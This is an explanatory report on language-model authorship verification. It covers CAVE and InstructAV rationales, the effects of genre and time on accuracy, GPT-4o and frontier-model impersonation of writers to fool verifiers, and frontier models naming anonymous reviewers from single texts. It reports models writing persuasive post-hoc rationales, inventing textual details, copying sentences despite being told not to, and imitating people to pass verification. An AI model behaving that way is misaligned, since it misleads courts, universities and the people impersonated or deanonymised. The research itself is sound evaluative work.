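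One published explanation compares a review of a soap-opera awards show with a review of *Father of the Bride*. InstructAV correctly answers that one person wrote both. It cites "Very good!" as unconventional capitalisation for emphasis, although sentences conventionally start with a capital letter. It also calls the punctuation of both texts consistent, but in the opening lines only the second review has spaces before its commas. If the prompt had stated that the authors were different, GPT-3.5 could easily have presented that spacing as evidence.

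Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators checked only whether explanations were coherent and fitted the texts. The researchers consider people poor judges of writing style and computers better at measuring frequencies. The explanations are also slow to produce, taking four to five days for 1,000 pairs of film reviews.

### How CAVE works

Ramnath and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as CAVE's teacher model and did not tell it the answers, because they wanted unbiased explanations. They gave it about 1,800 pairs of texts from each of three collections: film reviews, blog posts and fan fiction. The prompt asked for eight short explanations, one for each item on PromptAV's list, from punctuation to "any other relevant aspect". Each explanation had to end with YES, NO or MAYBE as a sub-conclusion on whether the texts were similar in that respect. The model then scored the likelihood of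 shared authorship from 0 to 1 and gave a final YES or NO.

GPT-4 Turbo answered twice for each pair, which produced 10,600 responses. A program discarded any response that lacked the right structure, lacked a numerical score or contradicted itself. That left 7,237, about 68 per cent.

None of these filters checked whether the verdict was right. The researchers' figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo was correct on roughly 70 to 76 per cent of the test pairs for which it gave a usable yes or no. If it did about as well on the training pairs, roughly 24 to 30 per cent of CAVE's training examples contained a wrong verdict and reasons supporting it.

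Ramnath and colleagues used LoRA to train the student model, Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. In about 12 hours of training, it learned to write all eight explanations before the score and the verdict. The researchers released their code and data but not the trained model, so another examiner would have to repeat the training and might get slightly different verdicts.

### Measuring consistency

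The filter for contradictions is a measure called Cons-R-L, which stands for consistency between rationale and label. Let Y, N and M be the numbers of YES, NO and MAYBE sub-conclusions, and let s be the score. A response is consistent if it meets the conditions for its verdict:

verdict YES: s ≥ 0.5 and Y + M > N

verdict NO: s ≤ 0.5 and N + M > Y

A consistent response gets 1 and any other gets 0. A system's Cons-R-L is its average over all responses.

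In the researchers' example of two film reviews, the sub-conclusions are YES for abbreviations and idioms (Y = 2), MAYBE for punctuation and sentence structure (M = 2), and NO for capitals, writing style, tone and "any other relevant aspect" (N = 4). The score is 0.375 and the verdict is NO. The response is consistent because the score is below 0.5 and N + M is greater than Y.

The score in this example also equals the average of the sub-conclusions if YES counts as 1, MAYBE as 0.5 and NO as 0, since (2 + 1) / 8 = 0.375. The prompt contains no instruction to average them, so the model may have calculated the score from its own sub-conclusions.

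The measure is lenient because a MAYBE supports either verdict. A response with three YES, three NO, two MAYBE and a score of 0.5 would pass with either verdict. This seems to matter little in practice, because among the teacher's responses that passed, MAYBE made up 16 to 22 per cent of the support for YES verdicts and 25 to 39 per cent of the support for NO verdicts.

A more serious weakness is that anyone can calculate Cons-R-L without reading the two texts or the explanations. If a model wrote nonsense in all eight explanations but kept the same sub-conclusions, its score would not change.

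The word "faithful" is confusing here too. Ramnath and colleagues ask whether the sub-conclusions are "faithful (overall)" to the final label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) similarly defines faithfulness as whether a rationale supports the predicted answer. Both uses describe consistency between the reasons and the verdict, which a model can achieve by choosing the verdict first and then writing reasons to fit it.

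### Accuracy and consistency

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, with Cons-R-L in brackets where the researchers could calculate it. Each collection had 1,000 test pairs, and in half of them the same author wrote both texts.

| System | Film reviews | Blogs | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional classifier using word or character counts | 59.7 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, PromptAV | 73.0 | 62.2 | 57.0 |
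| GPT-4 Turbo, CAVE's prompt | 67.6 (0.86) | 57.7 (0.73) | 52.2 (0.67) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CAVE's prompt and solved examples | 71.3 (0.94) | 64.0 (0.97) | 61.7 (0.86) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, CAVE's prompt and solved examples | 53.8 (0.98) | 62.3 (0.99) | 48.1 (0.93) |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on chain-of-thought rationales | 65.7 | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on PromptAV rationales | 76.2 | 61.3 | 58.7 |
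| CAVE | 74.1 (0.99) | 60.6 (1.00) | 62.6 (0.99) |

CAVE roughly matched GPT-4 Turbo, a far larger model. Its 0.9-point lead on fan fiction is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points either way for each figure. Its accuracy on blogs and fan fiction is far too low for use in court.

The near-perfect consistency doesn't make the verdicts more trustworthy. CAVE was wrong about 394 of the 1,000 blog pairs, and nearly every wrong verdict came with a consistent rationale. The chat version of Llama 3, without fine-tuning, had a consistency of 0.93 on fan fiction but did slightly worse than chance.

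CAVE scored almost 20 points lower than InstructAV on film reviews, but the two systems were evaluated on different tests. InstructAV was also trained on 10,000 pairs with correct labels, while CAVE's film-review version was trained on 2,354 examples with labels predicted by its teacher model.

Ramnath and colleagues also tested each version of CAVE on the other collections. The version trained on film reviews scored 61.2 per cent on fan fiction, close to the 62.6 per cent scored by the version trained on fan fiction. They conclude that learning the output format matters more than learning the genre. The version trained on blogs does not fit this conclusion, since it scored only 45.3 per cent on fan fiction and its consistency fell to 0.77.

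### Checking CAVE's claims against the texts

Three annotators checked CAVE's rationales for 150 pairs, 50 from each collection. For each of the eight explanations in a rationale, they judged whether the details it mentioned were in the texts, whether its claims were correct, and whether it supported its own answer of YES, NO or MAYBE. The last check did not cover the final verdict. All three annotators agreed that the details were in the texts for 77.8 per cent of explanations, that the claims were correct for 84.6 per cent, and that the explanation supported its own answer for 90.4 per cent.

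Ramnath and colleagues treat the remaining 22.2 per cent on the first check as invented details. That may be too harsh, because one dissenting annotator was enough to put an explanation in this group. Even so, at least one annotator objected to nearly two of the eight explanations in an average rationale.

CAVE did worst on the features that are easiest to check. All three annotators approved the details about punctuation in only 63 of 150 rationales, compared with 140 for tone and mood. CAVE described dashes, ellipses and brackets that weren't there. The researchers suggest this is because language models struggle with individual characters. Vague claims are also harder to fault than claims about punctuation, since few annotators will insist that a blog post is not "reflective". A high score for tone is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than a high score for punctuation would be.

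The annotators also found that CAVE treated features of a whole collection as habits of individual authors. The fan-fiction texts all had double quotation marks in place of apostrophes, as in *it"s*, and CAVE cited these as evidence of a shared author. It did the same with "urlLink", which the blogging platform apparently inserted wherever a post had a link. The annotators noticed because they had read many of the texts, while CAVE is given only two at a time.

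Some of these errors can get past human checkers. In the sample evaluation that Ramnath and colleagues showed their annotators, CAVE's output describes a post announcing an event as using the abbreviation "URL", but the post contains only "urlLink". The claim that "URL" is in capitals loses marks, but the explanation that treats "URL" as the writer's abbreviation gets full marks.

### What the student learns

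InstructAV's student model learned from explanations that a teacher model wrote to support an answer it had been given. These explanations are good training in writing a persuasive case, but they include no examples of weighing evidence before reaching a conclusion.

CAVE avoids this problem, though its filter creates a milder version of it. The consistency check rejected every response whose final answer was MAYBE and many whose sub-conclusions were split. The student model was therefore trained only on examples with a definite verdict, and it always answers YES or NO, whereas a human examiner can say that the evidence is inconclusive.

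Imitating a teacher may also make the written reasons less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter student model on a stronger teacher model's reasoning about medical exam questions. The student's accuracy rose from 72.9 to 76.3 per cent, but the error rate of its reasoning steps rose from 30.6 to 50.3 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for the teacher. Errors increased even on questions the student answered correctly both before and after training. Another language model judged the steps, and a clinical expert who checked 150 of them without knowing their source found the same pattern.

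According to Jiang and colleagues, the risk arises in tasks where a short answer does little to constrain a long explanation. A yes-or-no verdict with eight explanations fits that description. Ramnath and colleagues did not compare CAVE's explanations with those Llama 3 wrote before training, but the comparison would be worth making.

A student model may also copy its teacher's reasoning without learning to rely on the evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* by changing a fact in a scientific paper so that the paper supported a different answer. Of the questions it had answered correctly from the original paper, the student kept its old answer to 20.1 per cent before training on a teacher's written reasoning and 29.6 per cent afterwards. Similar edits to a questioned text could test whether a verifier's verdict depends on the features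 it cites.

Explanations can still be unreliable when a model is trained for consistency. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to link their explanations to the results of automatic checks. In a coding task, the link measured 98.6 per cent, but the explanations, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms.

*SCOTT* (2023) offers a partial remedy. Its teacher model also writes rationales for wrong answers, and the student model learns to give the wrong answer when given one of them. This encourages the answer to follow from the stated reasons, although the reasons may still be false. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ramnath and colleagues describe this kind of training.

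### The case for CAVE

Ramnath and colleagues describe CAVE's explanations as post-hoc rationalisation, meant to be useful to readers and not to reveal the model's inner workings. Zeng and colleagues object that a language model's explanation doesn't represent its reasoning. Their objection therefore doesn't refute CAVE, though it would refute an expert who told a jury that the explanation did represent the model's reasoning. Ramnath and colleagues also warn that a rationale may omit an important similarity or difference, and they tell users always to check it by hand.

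CAVE's explanations may affect its verdicts, because it writes them first. In the experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues, shuffling the reasons that came before the answer cut GPT-2's score from 67.2 to 34.6 per cent. What a student model writes before its answer can therefore affect that answer, though the result doesn't show that any particular reason decided the verdict.

The best argument for CAVE is that its format makes a bad rationale easier to expose. A defence expert with the trained model can rerun the comparison, check each explanation against the texts, and recount the sub-conclusions. In the film-review example, three of the four NO sub-conclusions rest on much the same observation, that one review is personal and the other detached. CAVE counts it under writing style, tone and "any other relevant aspect". If the expert counts it once, two sub-conclusions favour a shared author,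 two oppose it and two are undecided, so they don't support the verdict of "different authors".

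## How accuracy changes with genre, time and imitation

Some verifiers return only a label or a score, so the case for using them depends on their error rates. Researchers measure those rates on particular collections of text, which may differ from the texts in a real case. For example, a court may have to compare a threatening letter with ten-year-old emails, and a university may have to compare a lab report with a first-year essay.

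### Fine-tuned models

The fine-tuned Gemma 3 that beat GPT-5 is a verifier of this kind. Kiefer and colleagues trained it on their GerAV benchmark, which has more than 400,000 pairs of German posts from Reddit and Twitter. The score is the difference between the probabilities that the model gives to two possible answers:

score = P("yes") − P("no")

A positive score means "same author". No test author appeared in the training data. After training on a mixture of sources, Gemma averaged an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, an embedding model.

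Accuracy depended on how well the training texts matched the test texts. Gemma scored 0.11 higher on tweets after training on tweets than after training on Reddit posts, and 0.06 higher on Reddit posts after training on Reddit posts than after training on tweets. Across all the systems, scores were about 0.06 lower on pairs of Reddit posts from different subject areas than on pairs from the same area. A mismatch in language lowered scores more. Gemma's F1 on German tweets was 0.82 after training on German tweets, but 0.70 after training on the same number of English ones.

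A laboratory could avoid a mismatch by training on the kind of text in its cases, if it had enough of it. Cutting the training set from 80,000 pairs to 10,000 lowered F1 only from 0.83 to 0.79, but with 2,500 pairs F1 was 0.52, about what guessing would achieve. A large university could probably assemble 10,000 pairs of essays, but texts such as ransom notes are too scarce for a training set of that size.

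### Predicting one text from another

*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* describes a method that uses a language model without training it on authorship. In the earlier example of Ruth's two texts, her bread text would be the known text and her bicycle text the questioned one.

First, a chat model rewrites both texts in a neutral style and keeps the meaning. The bicycle text might become "The brake rubbed. I loosened the cable. The brake had settled by the afternoon. I rode home in the rain." A second model then receives the neutral bread text and Ruth's original as a worked example of turning plain prose into a particular style. After that it receives the neutral bicycle text. The model doesn't write anything. The program feeds it Ruth's actual bicycle sentence and records how probable the model finds each successive word or punctuation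 mark. The average of the logarithms is the score:

S(t₂ | t₁) = average of log P(next word of t₂ | neutral t₂, earlier words of t₂, neutral t₁, t₁)

Here t₁ is the bread text and t₂ is the bicycle text. A shared author should raise the score because the neutral version already contains most of the content, so what remains hard to predict is mostly style. In the bread example, Ruth joins short statements with ", so I" and a semicolon, which should make the same construction easier to predict in the bicycle text. Tom's clipped example would instead make the model assign more probability to missing subjects and exclamation marks, so Ruth's sentence would be harder to predict.

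The raw score can't be compared with a fixed threshold, because some texts are easy to predict whoever wrote them. The program therefore scores the questioned text again with unrelated "anchor" texts as the example, and subtracts a baseline derived from those scores. In an invented case where Tom's text is the only anchor, suppose the model gives Ruth's semicolon a probability of 0.20 after her own example and 0.02 after Tom's. The semicolon then contributes log₁₀(0.20/0.02), or +1, before averaging. The program then swaps the questioned text and Ruth's example, repeats the calculation and takes the mean of the two results.

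With ten anchors and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average F1 over eleven test sets was 0.75. Smaller models averaged 0.72 at eight billion parameters and 0.67 at one billion. STAR, the best embedding model in the comparison, averaged 0.70. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 0.57 with the PromptAV prompt and 0.30 with LIP.

Topic still seems to have helped. On Reddit paragraphs from the 2024 PAN competition, the F1 was 0.84 on the easiest set but 0.69 on the set where topic was least useful as a clue. STAR's F1 fell further, from 0.80 to 0.58.

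The anchors came from the same kind of text as the test pairs, which the researchers say isn't feasible in real cases. That may be too pessimistic, since experts do assemble the kind of reference collection that LambdaG also needs. But an expert who picked anchors from the wrong genre would get a misleading baseline, and the study did not measure how misleading. Without anchors, the average F1 fell to 0.70.

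An examiner could colour each word by its contribution to the score, as with LambdaG. But the probabilities come from a neural network with billions of parameters, so nobody could trace them back to a count in the suspect's writing.

### Journalists' articles and tweets

*CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verifiers can match an author's writing across genres. It collected 100 articles and 100 tweets from each of 500 journalists at the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*. From these it made 20,000 test pairs of each kind: two articles, two tweets, or one of each. It joined short tweets until each text had at least 500 characters.

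They also introduced SELMA, a verifier that uses a language model designed to produce embeddings. SELMA adds an instruction to retrieve stylistically similar text before one of the two texts and leaves the other unchanged. The instruction is supposed to make the embedding reflect style more than content. The verdict depends on the angle between the two embeddings.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The first two systems were trained on the same kind of pair they were tested on, but with texts by other journalists.

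| System | Two articles | Two tweets | Article and tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word and character sequences | 69.5 | 69.4 | 55.8 |
| LUAR | 73.7 | 72.9 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3 70B with PromptAV | 76.1 | 84.9 | 58.9 |
| SELMA without an instruction | 77.1 | 53.3 | 64.3 |
| SELMA with the instruction | 85.8 | 66.1 | 78.5 |

No system was best at everything. Llama's accuracy was almost 85 per cent on tweets but only 59 per cent when it compared an article with a tweet. The classifier in the first row did even worse when the training and test genres differed. After training on pairs of articles, it was right on about 49.5 per cent of pairs of tweets, which is no better than chance. Ma and colleagues found that it relied on features such as "said" in articles and hash signs in tweets, which are of little use in the other genre.

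Some of the high scores also depend on topic. Almost 98 per cent of these journalists write mainly about one topic, so two articles about cricket are more likely to share an author than one about cricket and one about elections. When Ma and colleagues restricted the test to journalists writing about global politics, Llama's accuracy on tweets fell from 84.9 to 65.9 per cent, and LUAR's from 72.9 to 61.8.

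They did not repeat this check for SELMA's verification verdicts, but they also used SELMA to pick an article's author from 75 candidates. Its accuracy on that task fell from 64 to 52 per cent when everyone wrote about global politics, while all the older methods improved. SELMA's 86 per cent on pairs of articles may therefore depend a good deal on subject matter.

### The same people in three genres

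AVShift, the German benchmark drawn from a fan-fiction site, separates the effects of genre and time better than earlier collections. Kiefer and colleagues built more than 150,000 pairs from 21 years of forum posts, reviews and stories, many by the same people. They dropped texts under 50 words and put no author in both the training and test sets. To make topic less useful as a clue, they took same-author pairs from different discussion threads, reviews of different stories, or different works of fan fiction.

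The study compared three verifiers: a classifier using more than 4,000 countable features, a multilingual embedding model, and a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion parameters. Gemma had the highest F1 on every test set. Its best scores within a genre were 0.89 for reviews, 0.80 for stories and 0.78 for forum posts.

Gemma scored about 0.2 lower on reviews when it had trained on stories or forum posts instead of reviews. Training on a mixture of genres largely solved this problem. The mixed version also beat versions trained specifically on the pair of genres in the test. It scored 0.77 on a review paired with a forum post, almost as high as on two forum posts. Pairs that included a story were much harder.

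Stories are also much longer than the other texts, so Kiefer and colleagues repeated the test with every text at 500 words and the same small number of pairs in each set. The best scores were 0.84 for reviews and 0.74 for both stories and forum posts, which confirms that reviews are easier on this site. Every cross-genre score fell to 0.67 or 0.68, so roughly one verdict in three was wrong. Mixed training no longer helped, and Gemma lost its clear lead over the simpler methods. Gemma's success across genres in the main test therefore depended on plenty of varied training data.

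The results are not limited to German. After training on mixed pairs of the journalists' articles and tweets, Gemma reached an F1 of 0.87 on such pairs, compared with 0.80 for SELMA.

Kiefer and colleagues also measured which stylistic features survive a change of genre:

stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres) / (variation between authors)

A feature's stability is 0.5 if an author's use of it varies half as much across genres as its use varies between authors. A score of zero or below means the feature varies at least as much across genres as between authors. About 80 per cent of the features scored above zero. The most stable included runs of exclamation marks and pairs of common words such as "nicht als" ("not as"). Many of the least stable were fragments of past-tense verbs such as "hatte" ("had"), probably because the past tense is more common in stories than in forum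 chat.

Which features are stable depends on the genres being compared, so an expert can't adopt them as a standard list. Kiefer and colleagues found the 100 most stable features for each pair of genres, and any two of these lists shared between 5 and 27 per cent of their features. A habit that stays the same in a person's reviews and forum posts may change in their stories.

### Texts written years apart

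Kiefer and colleagues sorted pairs within each genre by the time between the two texts, from less than a year to nine or ten years. Same-author and different-author pairs had the same gaps, so a verifier couldn't use the dates as a clue. As the gap grew, the F1 for reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Forum posts started lower and fell less, from 0.76 to 0.68. Much of the loss came early, with a large drop after the first year.

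The exact figures are uncertain because each set of reviews had only 446 pairs, but the decline was steady in all three genres. Its cause is less clear. Writers' habits change over ten years, but writers also move to new fictional worlds and subjects, which a verifier might mistake for a change of author. Users of a fan-fiction site may also be younger than the people in most court cases, and their writing may change faster.

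The F1 score also doesn't show whether false matches or missed matches increased, and a court or university would need to know.

Kiefer and colleagues conclude that unmodified models verify authorship reliably only when the texts come from a relatively short period. Even then, calling them reliable is too generous for use in court, because an F1 of 0.90 on reviews written less than a year apart means about one wrong verdict in ten.

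### Writing since ChatGPT

AVShift also covers the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kiefer and colleagues divided the texts into four periods, trained Gemma on three and tested it on the fourth. If chatbots had made people's writing more alike, texts from 2023 to 2025 should have been harder to verify.

Accuracy did not change consistently over time. Gemma did worst on the latest forum posts but best on the latest reviews, with an F1 of 0.89. For stories, the hardest period was 2011 to 2016.

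This is weak evidence that chatbots have made no difference. Nobody knows how many of the recent texts involved AI, and people who write fan fiction for pleasure may have little reason to have a chatbot write it. The result for forum posts also doesn't rule out a real effect in that genre.

Both texts in each pair came from the same period, so the experiment didn't test whether a verifier can match something a person wrote alone in 2021 with something they wrote with a chatbot's help in 2025. This comparison matters most to universities, because a student may write their first essays unaided and later ones with permitted help from a chatbot.

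### Finding an author's texts is a different task

Developers often test an embedding model by giving it one text and having it search a large collection for others by the same person. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 systems on this search task and on verification. The benchmark has 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. For each of 21,002 texts in the final test, the systems had to find another by the same person among 21,808 candidates.

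The table shows how often a system's top five choices included a text by the right author. It also gives the AUC for verification and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches have the same rate.

| System | Right author in first five | Verification AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 Large, an embedding model | 25.8% | 0.920 | 15.7% |
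| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.7% | 0.968 | 7.6% |
| Comparison of weighted character sequences | 19.7% | 0.837 | 21.9% |

The embedding model was the best of all 50 at searching, but it made about twice as many verification errors as Llama. This can happen because a search only has to rank the candidates for one text at a time, while verification applies the same threshold to every pair. Suppose a system scores Ruth's true match at 0.60 and her false matches at 0.50 or less, but scores Tom's true match at 0.80 and his highest false match at 0.70. It ranks both true matches first, but any threshold low enough to accept Ruth's true match also accepts Tom's false one. A company that advertises its product's search accuracy therefore hasn't shown that the product can verify a student's essay.

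Even Llama's AUC of 0.968 is less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues counted every wrong pairing in the collection, apparently including pairs as easy to reject as a Korean news story and a Spanish poem. A false-match rate of 7.6 per cent would still give each text about 1,650 false matches among the 21,808 candidates, so a detective who searched a forum this way would be led to many innocent people.

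Verification improved with text length, with the lowest equal error rate falling from 10.4 per cent for texts of up to ten tokens to 4.8 per cent for those over 500. Search accuracy varied widely by genre. The best system had the right author in its top five results for 84 per cent of research papers, but only 12 per cent of shopping reviews and 9 per cent of film and other media reviews.

In AVShift, reviews were the easiest genre. Both the tasks and the texts differ, and a review on the fan-fiction site is often a chatty message to the story's author. An expert who cites an error rate for "reviews" therefore hasn't specified the kind of text precisely enough.

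### Imitation by GPT-4o

All these tests assume that nobody is imitating another writer. Zeng and Nini tested impersonation by giving GPT-4o samples of a target author's writing and instructing it to rewrite someone else's text in that style. The target authors came from collections of Enron emails, chat messages and British tweets. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single plain instruction to a procedure with several rounds of planning and selection.

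They ran the imitations through six verifiers, three of them neural networks, and converted the scores into calibrated likelihood ratios. Most ratios favoured a different author, and no kind of prompt was consistently more successful than the others. The ratios were strongest against the imitation tweets and weakest against the emails. AdHominem, an older neural network, was the weakest verifier, with many ratios close to 1. LambdaG rejected slightly fewer imitations than genuine texts by other people.

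Several verifiers rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69 per cent higher for the imitations, so a stranger's real email was more likely to pass as the suspect's than an imitation was. LUAR was also weak at rejecting genuine emails by other people. Because no rate can exceed 100 per cent, it must have rejected at most 59 per cent of them (100/1.69).

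Zeng and Nini offer a partial explanation. GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and were less predictable than the targets' own writing, whereas people repeat their favourite words and phrases. LUAR and STAR may therefore have been detecting AI text as well as verifying authorship.

If so, the same sensitivity could hurt honest people. A student who uses a chatbot to tidy up an essay, where the rules allow it, might get a verdict of "different authors" because the edits made the text too varied. The experiment didn't test texts like this.

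It also used only one source text for each collection. This kept the content constant, so differences between imitations reflected the attempt to copy each target. But the results for emails depend on how GPT-4o rewrote one text. For chats and tweets, the source was a sequence of unrelated messages that nobody would send as a single text.

### Newer models and copied sentences

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared six models available in January. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles for the models to imitate. For each reviewer, a model read three reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. Each model did this with two sets of reviews and two prompts per reviewer, producing 400 texts.

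They counted an imitation as successful if LUAR placed it closer to the real reviews than a threshold they had set using pairs of human reviews.

| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

The threshold doesn't separate human writers perfectly either. If the distances are roughly bell-shaped, Gupta and Ishihara's figures imply that about 7 per cent of pairs by two different people would also pass. Five of the six models may therefore have passed as the reviewer they were imitating less often than another human reviewer would have without imitating anyone.

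Gemini's success came largely from copying. Under the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the reviews it was given. The researchers found only 58 such matches between the two sets of each person's own reviews. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced the number only to 690. A linguist with access to the original reviews could easily spot the copying, but LUAR's score doesn't distinguish copied sentences from an imitated style.

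People with more consistent styles were easier to imitate, and the link was strongest for Gemini. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Since Gupta and Ishihara chose consistent writers, the models might have been even worse at imitating ordinary reviewers.

### When the verifier is another language model

In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) used four methods to have Qwen 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, write posts in the style of 50 bloggers. The prompts contained neutral summaries of what to write about. Three methods also gave the model examples or descriptions of the blogger's style, while the fourth, a control, gave it no information about the blogger.

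LUAR gave groups of posts by the same blogger an average similarity of 0.756, and groups by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.494 and 0.508 against their targets, and the control scored 0.484. The style information therefore raised the scores only slightly, and the imitations were less similar to their targets than different bloggers' posts were, on average, to each other.

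A second language model, GLM-4, was much easier to fool. Sawant gave it a text and one of the target blogger's real posts and asked whether the same person could have written both. It answered yes for 29 to 36 per cent of the imitations and 22 per cent of the control texts. The rate was only 30 per cent for the blogger's own posts, and 7 per cent for posts by other people. GLM-4 could therefore distinguish bloggers from one another to some extent, but not from their imitations.

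This should worry anyone who plans to use a prompted model as the verifier, though GLM-4 is weaker than the best current models and the blog posts date from 1999 to 2004.

### What the imitation tests leave out

None of these studies tested the strongest current models. The next section covers frontier models, including imitations of Reddit users by the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

The studies also assume an impostor who makes little effort. Zeng and Nini describe theirs as entry-level, relying on prompts alone. A determined impostor might do much more, including editing the text by hand. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded up to 78 per cent of the time. That figure is a maximum, not an average, but it is high enough that verifiers cannot be assumed safe from imitation.

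Results on emails, tweets and shopping reviews may also be a poor guide to results on university work. According to Zeng and Nini, Jemama and Kumar found that language models could imitate the style of academic essays after seeing a few examples. If a student had a chatbot imitate their earlier essays and the imitation succeeded, the verifier would answer "same author" and the imitation would go unnoticed.

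None of the three studies included human readers' judgments of the imitations. A message that every forensic test identifies as an imitation can still deceive the victim's family, as Jamie Starbuck's emails deceived some of their recipients.

### Applying an error rate to other texts

An error rate measured on one kind of text is usually too optimistic for another. AVShift gives an idea of how much this could matter in court. Suppose the verifier's errors fall equally on same-author and different-author pairs. The macro F1 is then the share of correct verdicts, and dividing it by the share of wrong ones gives the likelihood ratio for a verdict of "same author". This ratio is 9 (0.90/0.10) for reviews less than a year apart, but about 2.2 (0.69/0.31) for reviews nine or ten years apart. An expert who used a ratio of 9 for a ten-year gap would overstate the strength of the evidence about fourfold.

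An expert can't correct for the passage of time with a standard allowance, because over the same ten years on a single website, the F1 fell by 0.21 for reviews and 0.08 for forum posts. The study also didn't measure the combined effect of a change of genre and a gap of several years, which a court faces when it compares a recent letter with old emails.

Poor results on easy pairs of texts are a better guide to performance on hard pairs than good results are. If a tool is wrong about one in five pairs of essays from the same course and term, a university has little reason to expect it to do better when comparing a lab report with a two-year-old essay. The university still has to test the tool on harder pairs like this even if it is right about nearly all the easy ones.

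Universities can test a tool's accuracy across genres and over time because they hold years of work by former students. They could pair lab reports with essays from two years earlier, and count separately how often the tool wrongly flags a student's own work and how often it misses work by someone else. The sample has to be fairly large. If the tool wrongly flags 10 of 200 pairs written by the same student, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent.

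Courts often have no such collection. The expert should then tell the court that the error rate for this comparison is unknown, even if the method's published error rate for emails is very low.

If the defence argues that someone used a chatbot to imitate the defendant, the expert would have to test that hypothesis instead of the hypothesis that an ordinary stranger wrote the message. This would mean calibrating the verifier on imitations of the defendant by a model that the supposed impostor could have used. A likelihood ratio based on genuine emails by other people would not test the defence's claim, since LUAR, for example, rejected the two kinds of text at very different rates.

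## Frontier models that name an author from one text

A detective with an anonymous threat but no suspect has no known texts to compare it with. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Each model replied with a name, a list of observations that quoted the text, and a confidence level. The models had no list of candidates, no other writing samples, and no web access or other tools.

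This is authorship attribution in its most open form, because the author could be anybody. The study didn't test pairs of texts, so its results are not error rates for verification. The models' explanations are still worth examining because these models are much stronger than those behind PromptAV and CAVE.

In March, Schneier (2026) reported in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* on earlier research in which AI agents inferred from a handful of comments where someone lived, what they did and what interested them, then searched the web for that person. The models in the new study could notice the same details but had to connect them to a name from memory.

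Bradley Emi, a co-author of the study, works for Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, and the company gave the project credits. This matters most for the study's comparison of chatbots with Pangram's detector. The results in the next table count every text, including those that Pangram labelled as AI-written.

### How many authors the models named

The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hal Daumé, who co-wrote the study and had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this test alone to keep the reviews confidential. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author.

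| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Private reviews by six people | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| Recent research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| Recent stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Recent Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
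| Recent signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

These results are far better than chance, since someone guessing from a list of the ICML reviewers would be right only about once in 3,000 tries. The scoring was slightly lenient in places. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, names with an abbreviated first name or a missing middle name were accepted, and with exact matching Fable 5.2 scored 50.1 per cent. A fifth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was right less than 8 per cent of the time on every collection.

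Results also varied a lot within a collection. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79 per cent of comments in a Reddit forum about the programming language C++, but only 13 per cent in one about anthropology. It named the author of 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words, so the results are little evidence of how well the model could identify the author of a two-line threat.

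### Could the models have memorised the answers?

A model might have seen a text and its author's name together in training. The ICML reviews and their authors' names had never been public, which rules this out for the main result. For the public collections, Desai and colleagues used only texts that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. They also removed bylines and discarded Reddit comments that contained the author's username.

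Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, about ten days after data collection ended. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but later stages of training can include newer text, so the control against the model having seen the test text in training is weaker for its Reddit score. Opus 5.5's result of 17 per cent doesn't have this problem.

These precautions rule out a memorised answer, but the models could still have used information about the authors other than their writing style. If only three people study a narrow problem, a model can guess who reviewed a paper on it without recognising the reviewer's prose. Self-citations can also identify a reviewer. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80 per cent of those but 17 per cent of the others.

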